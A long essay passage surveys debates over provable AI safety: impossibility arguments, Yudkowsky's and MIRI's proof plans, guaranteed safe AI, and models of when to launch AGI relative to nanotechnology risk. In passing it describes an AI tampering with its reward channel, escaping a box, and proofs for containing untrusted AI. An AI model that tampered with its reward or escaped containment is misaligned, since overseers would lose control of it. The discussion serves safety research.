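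Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts this reply in theory. He quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote that people "would be toast" if they had to control a finished machine from outer space, but that they can design the machine themselves. Yampolskiy answers that the designers will probably not care enough about safety. He estimates that safety-minded researchers are about 1% of the field, since a top machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if they were ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, they would have only about a 9% chance of building AGI first, and in the other 91% of cases people would face an arbitrary program.

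Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI, and this calculation does not use Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and even a careless engineer's program is not arbitrary. Modern AI is hard to verify for a different reason. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so someone could in principle check its response to every possible input of limited length. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice, and because the network's internal workings come from training rather than a programmer's plan, nobody has arranged them to make a shorter proof possible.

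### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

In January 2005, Yudkowsky described a safety proof in a post to SL4, a mailing list about the future of intelligence. The post, *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky 2005), defined friendliness as an invariant that a self-improving AI can be proved to obey, meaning a property that stays the same through every change. The proof would start from the AI's initial data and code and assume that its chips behave as their designers say. To handle hardware faults, he wanted to estimate how often transistors fail and require that a single flipped bit should not destroy the system. He followed the example of the engineer Eric Drexler, who had designed a nanoscale logic unit with a calculated failure probability of 10<sup>-64</sup>.

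One argument for requiring a proof is that small risks add up when an AI rewrites itself many times. Suppose it makes a million changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive every change is only about 37%. To keep the total risk below 1%, each change could have at most about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failure. To establish this by testing with 95% confidence, engineers would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure.

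In an undated message to another mailing list, Michael Wilson, the research director of a small AI company, defended a compromise in which designers would prove some hard limits on the AI's behavior, then calculate, perhaps using experiments, that it would probably stay friendly within them. He thought this was much better than informal methods but still risky, because any real uncertainty would compound during a takeoff and soon make the calculation worthless.

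Proofs do not have this weakness. In another message from 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He gave the example of proving a computer processor correct. No known algorithm could do that unaided in the age of the universe, but people can choose the intermediate results and let a machine verify the whole proof. He hoped that a self-improving AI could prove its own rewrites correct in this way, once it was at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician.

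A theorem does not help if it concerns the wrong property. Yudkowsky illustrated this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its reward and needs unlimited computing power. Someone might build a practical version and prove that it will always maximize its "reward channel". But the AI might change what the term referred to, from the big green button its makers press to a counter inside itself, and still satisfy the theorem. If the term continued to refer to the button, the AI would reshape the future to keep the reward as high as possible, with no regard for human lives.

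He therefore divided the work into four problems: finding a class of properties that a self-improving AI could provably keep, designing an AI that proves it keeps one of them, finding a reliable way to translate a human intention into such a property, and intending something good. He wanted the AI to help with the translation by checking the whole process of its own creation for mistakes. He hoped to verify this step with "say, 90% probability", so even the leading advocate of proofs did not expect certainty. He agreed with Goertzel that turning human wishes into mathematics was a large unsolved problem, but thought people should solve it before they built an AGI.

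He had less patience with claims that it was impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he observed that such a claim covers every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it. In 2006 he wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show that an AI cannot change itself repeatedly while keeping the total chance of corrupting its goals knowably low, and that programmers cannot knowably tie its decisions to the results they want. Neither Legg's theorem nor Rice's shows this.

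A better objection may be Goertzel's prediction that once people had linked their brains to an advanced AGI, most old human ideas, including physical law and Friendly AI, would seem "extremely limited and ridiculous". People often abandon childhood goals because they come to understand the world differently. If an AI's concepts changed as much as Goertzel expected, a property its designers had defined in today's concepts might no longer apply to anything in the AI's picture of the world.

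### What a proof leaves uncertain

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (October 2013), Muehlhauser tried to clarify what "provable" means, using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also find the factors of a very large number. Cryptographers call such a system provably secure, but the proof only shows that breaking it is as hard as factoring, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

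The definition of security can also leave out some kinds of attack. Soon after Rabin published his system, Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking its user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Attackers have also worked out secrets from a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually ignore. Some proofs are wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a "provably secure" digital signature with a four-page proof that contained an error, and two years later another group showed how to break it.

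Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captured everything people care about, or that the reasoning contained no mistakes. He expected friendliness to be harder to define formally than security or safety properties, because the definition involves a lot of philosophy, at which humans are "notoriously bad". A proof would still give people more confidence in an AI than they could otherwise have.

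*The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on gwern.net, applies the problem of mistakes in proofs to existential risk in general. If one proof in a hundred contained a serious mistake, a proof that put the chance of disaster at one in a billion would justify only about 99% confidence in that figure. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post critical of the Singularity Institute, similarly argues that the institute's friendliness proof might be wrong, and that any AGI people could actually build would have to stray far from the mathematics that inspired it.

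Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly", and that he could not find Yudkowsky using that one. A year later a reader sent him several passages that came close. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. Goertzel had therefore partly misread MIRI, but wording like this made the mistake easy.

Near the end of the post, Muehlhauser also weakened his case by summing up MIRI's message as a claim that an AI might work if its designers prove it correct, and "definitely won't work" if they don't. His examples support the first half, but he gave no argument for the second, which is a stronger form of the Scary Idea.

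MIRI was a long way from a proof of any kind. Its technical research agenda called methods for verifying programs "absolutely crucial" but left them out because other researchers were already working on them. MIRI concentrated on questions that ordinary AI research might never answer. In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained his plans to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. According to the funder's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

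### Newer claims of impossibility

In one of his own proofs, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that must obey every order and is told "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. This proves that nothing can obey every possible order, but people do not need such an AI to be safe. An AI that ignored contradictory commands would fail Yampolskiy's test without endangering anyone.

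He also reprints a proof by Dustin Juliano that the "global control problem" has no solution. Juliano argues that if somebody builds an AI and proves it safe, somebody else can alter the program, remove the safeguards and distribute the result. Juliano assumes that a solution must prevent everyone from ever running an unsafe AI, so his proof does not settle whether the original AI was safe.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as an AGI only if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Its main result is that no system can be all three. The proof resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. It uses a program that consults the system about whether the program will stop, then does the opposite of what the system predicts. A system that never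 makes false claims cannot answer whether this program will stop. A person who trusts the system knows that it will not answer, and can work out from this what the program will do. The person has then solved a problem that the system cannot, so the system is not an AGI.

The proof depends heavily on these definitions. A system that could cure every disease would not count as an AGI if it failed on one such puzzle, and a system that made only true claims could still give accurate instructions for building a weapon. The distinction between safety and trust is more useful. A system may be safe even if nobody has the tools to show it, and people may trust a dangerous one because they have too little evidence or a mistaken theory.

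Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and he thinks anything less than complete safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He says people should consider limited moratoriums and even partial bans on some kinds of AI. He agrees with Goertzel that a proof of safety is impossible, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

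The idea of a safety proof returned in the 2020s in a form that does not require a complete understanding of the AI's mind. *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the observation that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People would therefore require a proof that the AI's code meets their safety rules, and build hardware that cannot run code without one. An untrusted AI could write the code and search for the proof, because a simple program can check the result. The paper also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to translate what they find inside neural networks into formal terms.

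David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the approach its present name and structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, which people can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model and the specification are the formal environment and the formal definition of friendliness that Goertzel and Pitt thought might be unattainable.

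The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has been the main public funder of this work. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the case for it there. The whole plan depends on the belief, stated in the full text from ARIA, that people will eventually be able to build mathematical models that humans can audit, covering all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing requires. This prediction is very ambitious and has not been demonstrated. In August 2026 ARIA made the work part of a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

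Critics mostly attack the world model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that engineers who predict how real-world systems will perform always treat their figures as estimates, not guarantees. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. The post contends that many advocates promise guarantees when their methods can deliver only estimates. This criticism is fair when applied to the strongest claims in *Provably safe systems*, but less so when applied to a plan for numerical bounds, provided the bounds include the chance that the model is wrong.

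The LessWrong page for *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* illustrates the problem with software. Engineers can prove that a program is secure against attack. But to prove that the program is no threat to anything else, they would have to list every way its actions might harm the rest of the world, including sequences of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database.

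Supporters of formal methods reply that the alternative, testing, is worse. Testers who try to provoke an AI into bad behavior can find faults, but they can't show that none remain, and a powerful AI might find the ones they missed. This is a good reply for limited properties. Engineers can already prove that a program will use only certain functions of the operating system, cannot change certain parts of itself, or will finish within a fixed number of steps. Such proofs could help contain an untrusted AI, but they don't show that it would be safe to release.

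### When AI does the mathematics

Yudkowsky's 2005 condition, an AI as good at deduction as a human mathematician, no longer seems far off. AI systems now prove major theorems and write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step.

This removes much of the obstacle of missing mathematics. If a safety proof needs new results in several fields, researchers can now expect to get them much faster than Goertzel and Pitt could have hoped. But somebody still has to state the theorem. The first of Yudkowsky's four problems, to find a class of properties that a self-improving AI could provably keep, requires good definitions before anyone can start on a proof. AI's success with conjectures that mathematicians stated long ago is weaker evidence that it can write those definitions.

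Lean also nearly removes the danger of a mistake in the proof. Cryptographers overlooked the error in the four-page signature proof for two years, but a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. This matters even more when an AI has written the proof, since people have to trust only the checker, not the AI. As proofs become easier to produce, engineers should be able to verify much more of the ordinary software and hardware around an AI. Easier proofs would not resolve Goertzel's complaint about GOLEM, which concerned the computation needed to run a provable design.

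Friendliness still has no formal definition. In *How much friendliness is enough*, an old LessWrong thread, a commenter asked which of two requests to an AI would be easier to formalize. The first was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the prime numbers, without escaping from its box. The second was to do whatever humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" calls for, Yudkowsky's phrase for what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Someone answered that the two seemed about equally hard. The Riemann hypothesis already had a precise mathematical statement, so the difficulty in the first request is defining what it means to stay in the box. Nobody has an agreed mathematical definition of that, let alone of humanity's volition.

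AI can help researchers write much larger models of the environment and deduce their consequences. For a chip or a computer network, such a model may be good enough to rely on. A model of a whole society would have to predict how people and other AIs respond, and the only way to check those predictions is to compare them with what happens, which a proof checker can't help with.

Events have also happened in a different order from the one the Institute planned. Developers had no proof of safety when they built the neural networks that can now supply the mathematics, just as Goertzel had wanted to build toddler-level AGIs without one. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter suggested using AGIs of limited ability to work on the safety proof, and this has become a practical option. People can accept a proof from such a system without trusting the system. If they also ask it to define safety, they will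 have to judge the definition themselves.

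## Which dangerous technology should come first

While researchers look for a proof that AGI is safe, work on other dangerous technologies continues, and one of them may arrive first. If AGI comes first and turns out well, it can help people manage nanotechnology. People who survive the arrival of nanotechnology first will still have to face AGI, and nanotechnology will be of little help with that.

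The order in which dangerous technologies arrive can change the total risk. As an invented example, suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if it arrives before AGI, that AGI has a 30% chance of doing so in either order, and that a successful AGI would cut the danger from nanotechnology to 2%. If AGI comes first, humanity survives both with a probability of 70% × 98%, so the total risk is about 31%. If nanotechnology comes first, the probability of survival is 80% × 70%, so the total risk is 44%. Facing AGI first is safer in this example, even though AGI is the more dangerous technology, because its danger is the same in either order and a friendly AGI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology.

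The example assumes that somebody will eventually build AGI. If nobody ever did, the only risk would be the 20% from nanotechnology. It also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology came first and researchers used the extra years to reduce the danger of AGI from 30% to 10%, the total risk would be 28%, slightly less than if AGI had come first. But if nanotechnology gave careless people much better computers and raised the danger of AGI to 40%, the total risk would be 52%.

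### Nanotechnology as a deadline for AI

Yudkowsky (1999) argued for this order more than a decade before Goertzel's post, in *Major Technologies*, an email to a transhumanist mailing list. He predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive" and that somebody would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. He thought humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI", and he expected the outcome to be decided by about 2025.

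In another message from early 1999, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his dates. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to a superhuman level. On these estimates, the war would come first unless somebody sped up AI. He was therefore not "being picky" about what kind of Singularity (the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence) he would accept.

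That August, a correspondent objected that a superintelligent AI would be a much worse weapon than nanotechnology, because people could avoid or trick mindless goo, but an AI would keep inventing new ways to defeat them. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that everyone would be just as dead either way, and that "an AI can have a conscience". He was more afraid of deliberate weapons than of accidents. He guessed that military goo would appear three months after nanotechnology and shields against accidental goo after a year, but that there would never be a shield against military goo. He did nothing to oppose nanotechnology, because he could influence only the people already working on it, who were probably the best ones to have it.

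He also raised a difficulty for his own position, which was that perhaps any technology that can save the world can destroy it two years earlier. An AI might be useful as a weapon before it could protect anyone. He hoped that AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that no intermediate stage would last long enough to matter. Goertzel expected gradual progress, so he could not rely on this answer.

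Yudkowsky (2000) published a full strategy, *The Plan to Singularity*, on New Year's Day. He estimated that if work continued at its current rate and none of the other technologies came first, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 or earlier, AI in 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. He thought AI could catch up with nanotechnology but uploading could not, because AI was relatively easy to speed up with money and programmers. His target for AI was 2010, and he preferred 2005. He argued that even people who thought uploaded humans would be kinder than an AI should not sabotage AI projects, since the infighting would make a nanotechnological war more likely.

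The plan gives an example of how to compare risky choices. One action leads to a 30% chance of such a war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another to 20% and 45%. Yudkowsky recommended multiplying each probability by the value of the outcome, though he admitted that he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision. He did not say which action was better. The second gives up five percentage points of success to avoid ten points of war, so it is better if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. A slower and more careful AI project might offer a similar trade.

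He also planned for losing the race. People could design survival stations in space so that some humans would outlive a war on Earth. But he thought the best preparation was to design an AI in advance for the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Their raw computing power would compensate for the AI's limited intelligence.

The deadline seemed even closer a year later. In an early 2001 email, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. By then he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which had guessed in October 2000 that its own AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. So in its early years the Institute hurried to build AI partly for a reason that Goertzel also gave in 2010.

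Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so these texts are poor evidence of what he believed in 2010. But they do show that he was once willing to rush because he did not yet think a competent, well-meaning team would probably kill everyone by mistake. In the plan, he was content to leave the AI's design to whichever engineer understood it best, because he thought such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

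### Bostrom on speed and care

Bostrom also concluded that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he wrote that superintelligence would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defenses against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

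In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) asked whether people should hurry or delay the development of superintelligence. He wrote that it could eliminate disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans, but that its builders might make it serve only themselves or mistakenly give it a disastrous goal, such as manufacturing paperclips. He thought somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually if it was feasible, so humanity would have to take this gamble at some point. Taking it before nanotechnology arrived might avoid a second gamble on that technology. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people implemented superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

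Goertzel and the Institute could both have accepted that sentence, because Bostrom did not say what to do when care takes time. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that choosing the first superintelligence's main goal was of the utmost importance and that humanity's whole future might depend on it, which supports the Institute's insistence on getting the design right. He also claimed that the gamble on superintelligence is probably unavoidable and should come before nanotechnology, which supports Goertzel's impatience.

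He also expected the first superintelligence to develop advanced nanotechnology quickly. Building AGI first would therefore not prevent nanotechnology, and would probably bring it sooner. People would be safer only if the AGI wanted to protect them and was able to.

### Yudkowsky's preferred order in 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter's twelfth section discusses how AI interacts with other technologies.

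He argued that a small group with enough money and talent can speed up a technology. Slowing one down usually takes a majority, such as most of a legislature or most countries, and stopping one altogether tends to require everybody. He therefore suggested that people first ask how much they can speed up or slow down each technology, and then which ones they would like to see first.

Nanotechnology's supporters usually hoped to develop defenses before weapons. Yudkowsky doubted they could, because an attack tends to require less sophistication than a defense against it. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. If he was right, people would need other help with nanotechnology, and AI was an obvious candidate.

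To decide the order, he asked whether AI would help people deal with nanotechnology and whether nanotechnology would help them deal with AI. He thought success with AI would help considerably with nanotechnology. He could not see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier to build, and he thought it would make unfriendly AI easier, because people with more computing power need less understanding to build an AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence by brute force, with no understanding.

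Earlier in the chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a responsible international consortium that develops nanotechnology and manages all its direct dangers. It prevents accidents, sets up defenses against malicious self-copying machines and restricts access to the most powerful tools. But computers built with nanotechnology, among its first and safest-looking products, become widely available, and somebody uses one to brute-force an AI that kills everyone. In 2000, he had recommended brute-forcing an AI on the same kind of computer as the best way to rescue humanity if nanotechnology came first. By 2008 he had changed his mind about what an AI built without much understanding would do.

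He extended the reasoning to other technologies, arguing that if one carries a risk of catastrophe and makes AI neither easier nor harder, people should prefer to face AI first, other things being equal. He counted anything that increases computing power as a net harm. Making humans more intelligent would help with Friendly AI, but he warned that it might be no easier or safer than Friendly AI itself, and that people might not be able to develop it first.

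Yudkowsky concluded that he would "greatly prefer" Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology. In 1999 he would have accepted almost any superhuman intelligence coming first. His later argument compares the results of succeeding with each technology, so it gives no reason to hurry an AI that will probably fail.

### Where Goertzel and the Institute disagreed

Goertzel and Yudkowsky both wanted a beneficial AGI to come before nanotechnology. They disagreed about whether an AGI without a proof of safety has a fair chance of being beneficial.

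Suppose that people must either launch an AGI without a safety proof before nanotechnology arrives, or finish the proof and launch after nanotechnology arrives. An AGI with a proof still has a 10% chance of being fatal, because the proof may rest on a false assumption. As before, a successful AGI cuts the danger from nanotechnology to 2%. The table gives the total risk of extinction for each choice, using two values for the danger from nanotechnology without AGI.

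| Chance that an unproven AGI is fatal | Total risk if people launch it first | Total risk if they finish the proof (nanotechnology 20% dangerous) | Total risk if they finish the proof (nanotechnology 70% dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 28% | 73% |
| 30% | 31% | 28% | 73% |
| 95% | 95% | 28% | 73% |

If the risk from nanotechnology is 20%, launching an unproven AGI and waiting for a proof are equally risky when the AGI has about a 27% chance of being fatal. If the risk from nanotechnology is 70%, which is about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was in 1999, they are equally risky at about 72%. So someone who thinks an unproven AGI has a 95% chance of killing everyone should wait even if nanotechnology is a terrible threat, while someone who puts the chance at 10% should launch even if nanotechnology is only a modest threat. These two people could agree on every fact about nanotechnology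 and on the best order for the two technologies, and still give opposite advice.

The case for launching AGI is harder to apply to Goertzel's own plan, because the toddler-level AGIs he wanted to start with would be too weak to protect the world from nanotechnology. An AGI able to do that would have to be very capable, and the Institute most feared capable systems.

AI that falls short of AGI could also bring dangerous nanotechnology closer. *Nanotech and AI*, a blog post by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, says people at the institute's meetings perennially ask which will come first. The post cites Drexler's prediction in *Engines of Creation* that automated design systems, even without human-level intelligence, would let people create nanosystems too complex for human designers. If so, rapid progress in AI might produce nanotechnology before it produces an AGI that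 can deal with it.

### Order, timing and two kinds of risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper also named the general policy of choosing the order in which technologies arrive "differential technological development". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) defines it as the idea that humanity should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) develops the idea. It is less demanding than a ban, since people need to change only which technology arrives first, and it resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion of hurrying some technologies and holding back others.

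AGI is hard to classify under this policy because it could be either the most dangerous technology or the most protective one. The Institute in effect separated the theory from the building, working on the theory of Friendly AI while urging others not to build AGI yet. Goertzel doubted that anyone could separate them, since he expected the theory to come from experiments on early AGIs. In his view, slowing AGI development would also slow the safety work.

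In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated the case for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology but added that such arguments for speed assume superintelligence is equally risky whenever people create it. If the risk falls as people prepare, delay might be better. He thought this especially plausible if superintelligence is much more dangerous than the other technologies. In 2003 he had written that people should act with great care and as soon as possible, without considering that the two might conflict.

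He also distinguished two kinds of risk, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and moving slowly does not in general change its size. Below, "background risk" means state risk from sources other than AGI, and "transition risk" means the one-off risk of launching AGI.

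People have a reason to leave a risky state quickly, but no general reason to hurry through a risky step. The EA Forum entry adds that natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks are plausibly often step risks and are much larger, so most existential risk is probably step risk. This weakens the general case for speed. But not all human-made risks are step risks. Once many people can make a deadly virus, for example, the danger continues until somebody finds a way to prevent it.

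Nanotechnology would pose both a step risk, from inventing it, and a state risk, from living with it afterwards. Even before it exists, it adds to the background risk for people deciding when to launch AGI, because each year of waiting brings some chance that nanotechnology will arrive and go wrong.

Preferring AGI first is therefore not always a reason to hurry. If AGI could be ready in 10 years and nanotechnology is 50 years away, people could spend another 30 years on safety and still have AGI first. Hurrying affects which comes first only when the two are close, or when nanotechnology is ahead, as Yudkowsky believed in 2000. Nobody knows the dates, so anyone deciding whether to wait has to compare the background risk that each extra year adds with the transition risk that a year of safety work removes.

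## How long it pays to wait

A short formula can weigh the two risks. Let h be the background risk per year and p<sub>0</sub> the chance that an AGI launched today would end the human race. Suppose that safety research cuts this transition risk by a fraction s each year, and that a successful AGI ends the background risk for good. People who wait T years have to survive the wait and then survive the launch, so

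probability of survival = e<sup>−hT</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−sT</sup>).

Suppose the transition risk is currently p, and a year of safety work removes a fraction s of it. Waiting one more year then lowers the risk by about s × p. But each year there is also a chance h that some other disaster strikes first and destroys a future that had a 1 − p chance of turning out well, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by h × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as s × p is larger than h × (1 − p). The two are equal when p = h/(h + s), so the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to that level, or immediately if it is already lower.

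Suppose that an AGI launched today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which leaves an 80% chance of survival. If safety work cuts this transition risk by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 30 years, when the transition risk is about 1%. The overall chance of survival is then 96%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best time is after about 8 years, when the transition risk is about 9%, and the overall chance of survival is 84%. In this second case, waiting about 19 years brings the chance of survival back down to 80%. If safety work cuts the transition risk by only 1% a year and the background risk is also 1%, it is best to launch now, because waiting another year would reduce the transition risk by 0.2 percentage points while the background risk lowered the chance of survival by 0.8 points.

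The table adds a slow but quiet world and repeats each case for someone who thinks an AGI launched today would have a 95% chance of killing everyone.

| Background risk per year | Yearly cut in transition risk | Launch when transition risk is | Best wait and survival if AGI is 20% dangerous today | Best wait and survival if AGI is 95% dangerous today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years, 96% | 46 years, 95% |
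| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years, 84% | 23 years, 72% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years, 84% | 235 years, 72% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none, 80% | 64 years, 26% |

The level of risk at which people should launch AGI does not depend on how dangerous it is today. Goertzel and the Institute argued mostly about today's danger, but if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, raising the estimate of today's risk from 20% to 95% adds only about 16 years to the best wait. The speed of safety work matters much more. With a background risk of 0.1%, slowing the yearly reduction from 10% to 1% adds 49 years for someone who puts today's risk at 20% and 189 years for someone who puts it at 95%.

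Binder reached this rule in 2021 with a model in which the only goal is to bring humanity to a permanently safe state. Bostrom calls that model "minimalist" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which goes on to build a model that counts the life-years of people now alive. The general form of Binder's rule doesn't require h or s to be constant. People should launch when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch is no higher than the yearly background risk. Binder's own example used a background risk of 0.1% and a 10% yearly cut in transition risk, which gives the 1% launch level in the table's first row. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

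### Waiting for a proof

Suppose people refuse to launch AGI until they have a perfect proof of safety, which takes 100 years. Their only risk is the background risk during the wait. If that risk is 0.1% a year, they have a 90% chance of survival, and if it is 1% a year, they have a 37% chance. Compared with launching an AGI today that has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, waiting for proof is safer at the lower background risk but much more dangerous at the higher one.

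If people wait for a proof that never comes, their chance of survival falls toward zero. With a background risk of 1% a year, the chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1%. The critics of the Singularity Institute were right that, as long as the background risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, people should eventually launch AGI however dangerous it is, because a small chance of survival is better than none.

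The table also shows a third option besides launching now or waiting for a proof, which is to wait until AGI is safer and then launch it without one. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this gives 96% survival in the quieter world and 84% in the more dangerous one. Waiting for a perfect proof would give better odds only if the proof arrived within about 40 years in the first world, or 17 in the second. Uncertainty about when a proof will come slightly strengthens the case for waiting for it. If there were a 1% chance of finding one each year, the average wait would be 100 years, but survival at the 1% background risk would be 50%, compared with 37% if the proof took exactly 100 years, because it might come early.

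The Institute could have replied that the third option exists only if the danger of an unproved AGI falls gradually. If an AGI that is nearly right is about as deadly as one that is badly wrong, the transition risk might stay near 95% until somebody finds a proof and then drop almost to zero. The choice would then be between AGI now and a proof later, and waiting 100 years would be better even at a background risk of 1% a year, since the chance of survival would be 37% instead of 5%. So the argument for delay until proof depends on how the risk falls as well as on how high it is.

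### If the background risk changes

The formula treats the background risk as constant, but Goertzel expected it to grow. Suppose it is 0.1% a year until nanotechnology arrives in ten years, then jumps to 1%. Suppose also that the risk from launching AGI starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. After ten years it is about 7%, which is too high to justify launching if the background risk stays at 0.1%, but low enough if it rises to 1%. The best time to launch is therefore when nanotechnology arrives, after 10 years instead of 30. This is a milder form of Yudkowsky's old deadline that doesn't require anyone to hurry until the danger is close.

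A falling background risk has the opposite effect. If the risk is 0.1% a year now and halves every 50 years, humanity has about a 93% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from these sources, even if nobody builds AGI. If the risk starts at 1% a year, the chance is about 49%. So waiting forever need not end in catastrophe if people can make the world safer without AGI.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy that divides its workers and scientists between ordinary consumption and safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. People in the model care little about the distant future, but as they become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive matters more to them, so they move resources into safety. As a result, the risk first rises and then falls. In this model, humanity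 is passing through a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

Growth can therefore reduce the total risk while raising the risk at the time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that people face more danger each year but for fewer years. Aschenbrenner illustrated this with a simulation in which the risk today is about 0.1% a year. With steady growth, humanity's chance of long-run survival was 19.3%. Doubling population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, from 1% to 2% for 30 years raised the chance to 20.8%. But a temporary boom, with faster population growth for 40 years and none for the next 40, lowered it by 0.17 percentage points, because it raised the risk for a while without making people permanently richer. The parameters were illustrative, and the risk took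 many centuries to rise and fall.

The outcome depends on how strongly consumption creates danger and how well safety spending reduces it. If danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and safety research achieves too little, catastrophe is inevitable. Aschenbrenner thought this case "surprisingly possible". In the moderate case, he concluded that stopping growth would hold the risk at a high level until a catastrophe happened, and that even a short stagnation could be harmful. He kept that conclusion in the 2020 version.

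A critic in a forum thread about Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the risk might fall to nearly zero if growth stopped, since much of the danger may come from new research. Existing nuclear weapons, however, would remain dangerous without any further research. Another commenter quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who complained that the model treats safety policy as a single decision in which the whole world weighs consumption against danger. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged that countries probably spend too little on safety because each benefits when others pay. He took the model to show the best policy an impatient public would choose.

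A third objection, according to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, is that technology rather than consumption plausibly drives the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument on that basis in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They suppose that each level of technology carries a yearly risk, so faster progress reduces the time spent at each level. If the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero, faster progress lowers the total risk. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. They compare stagnation to sending the world back to 1924 over and over. The risk may have been lower in 1924 than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in disaster.

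Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that this argument applies only if everything speeds up together, which limits its support for faster AGI. In one of their examples, new technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on the technology. Speeding up the technology can then turn a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. An AGI project that hurries while safety research continues at its usual pace is in a similar position. They add that hurrying does not reduce a fixed transition risk, which people could avoid only by never making the invention.

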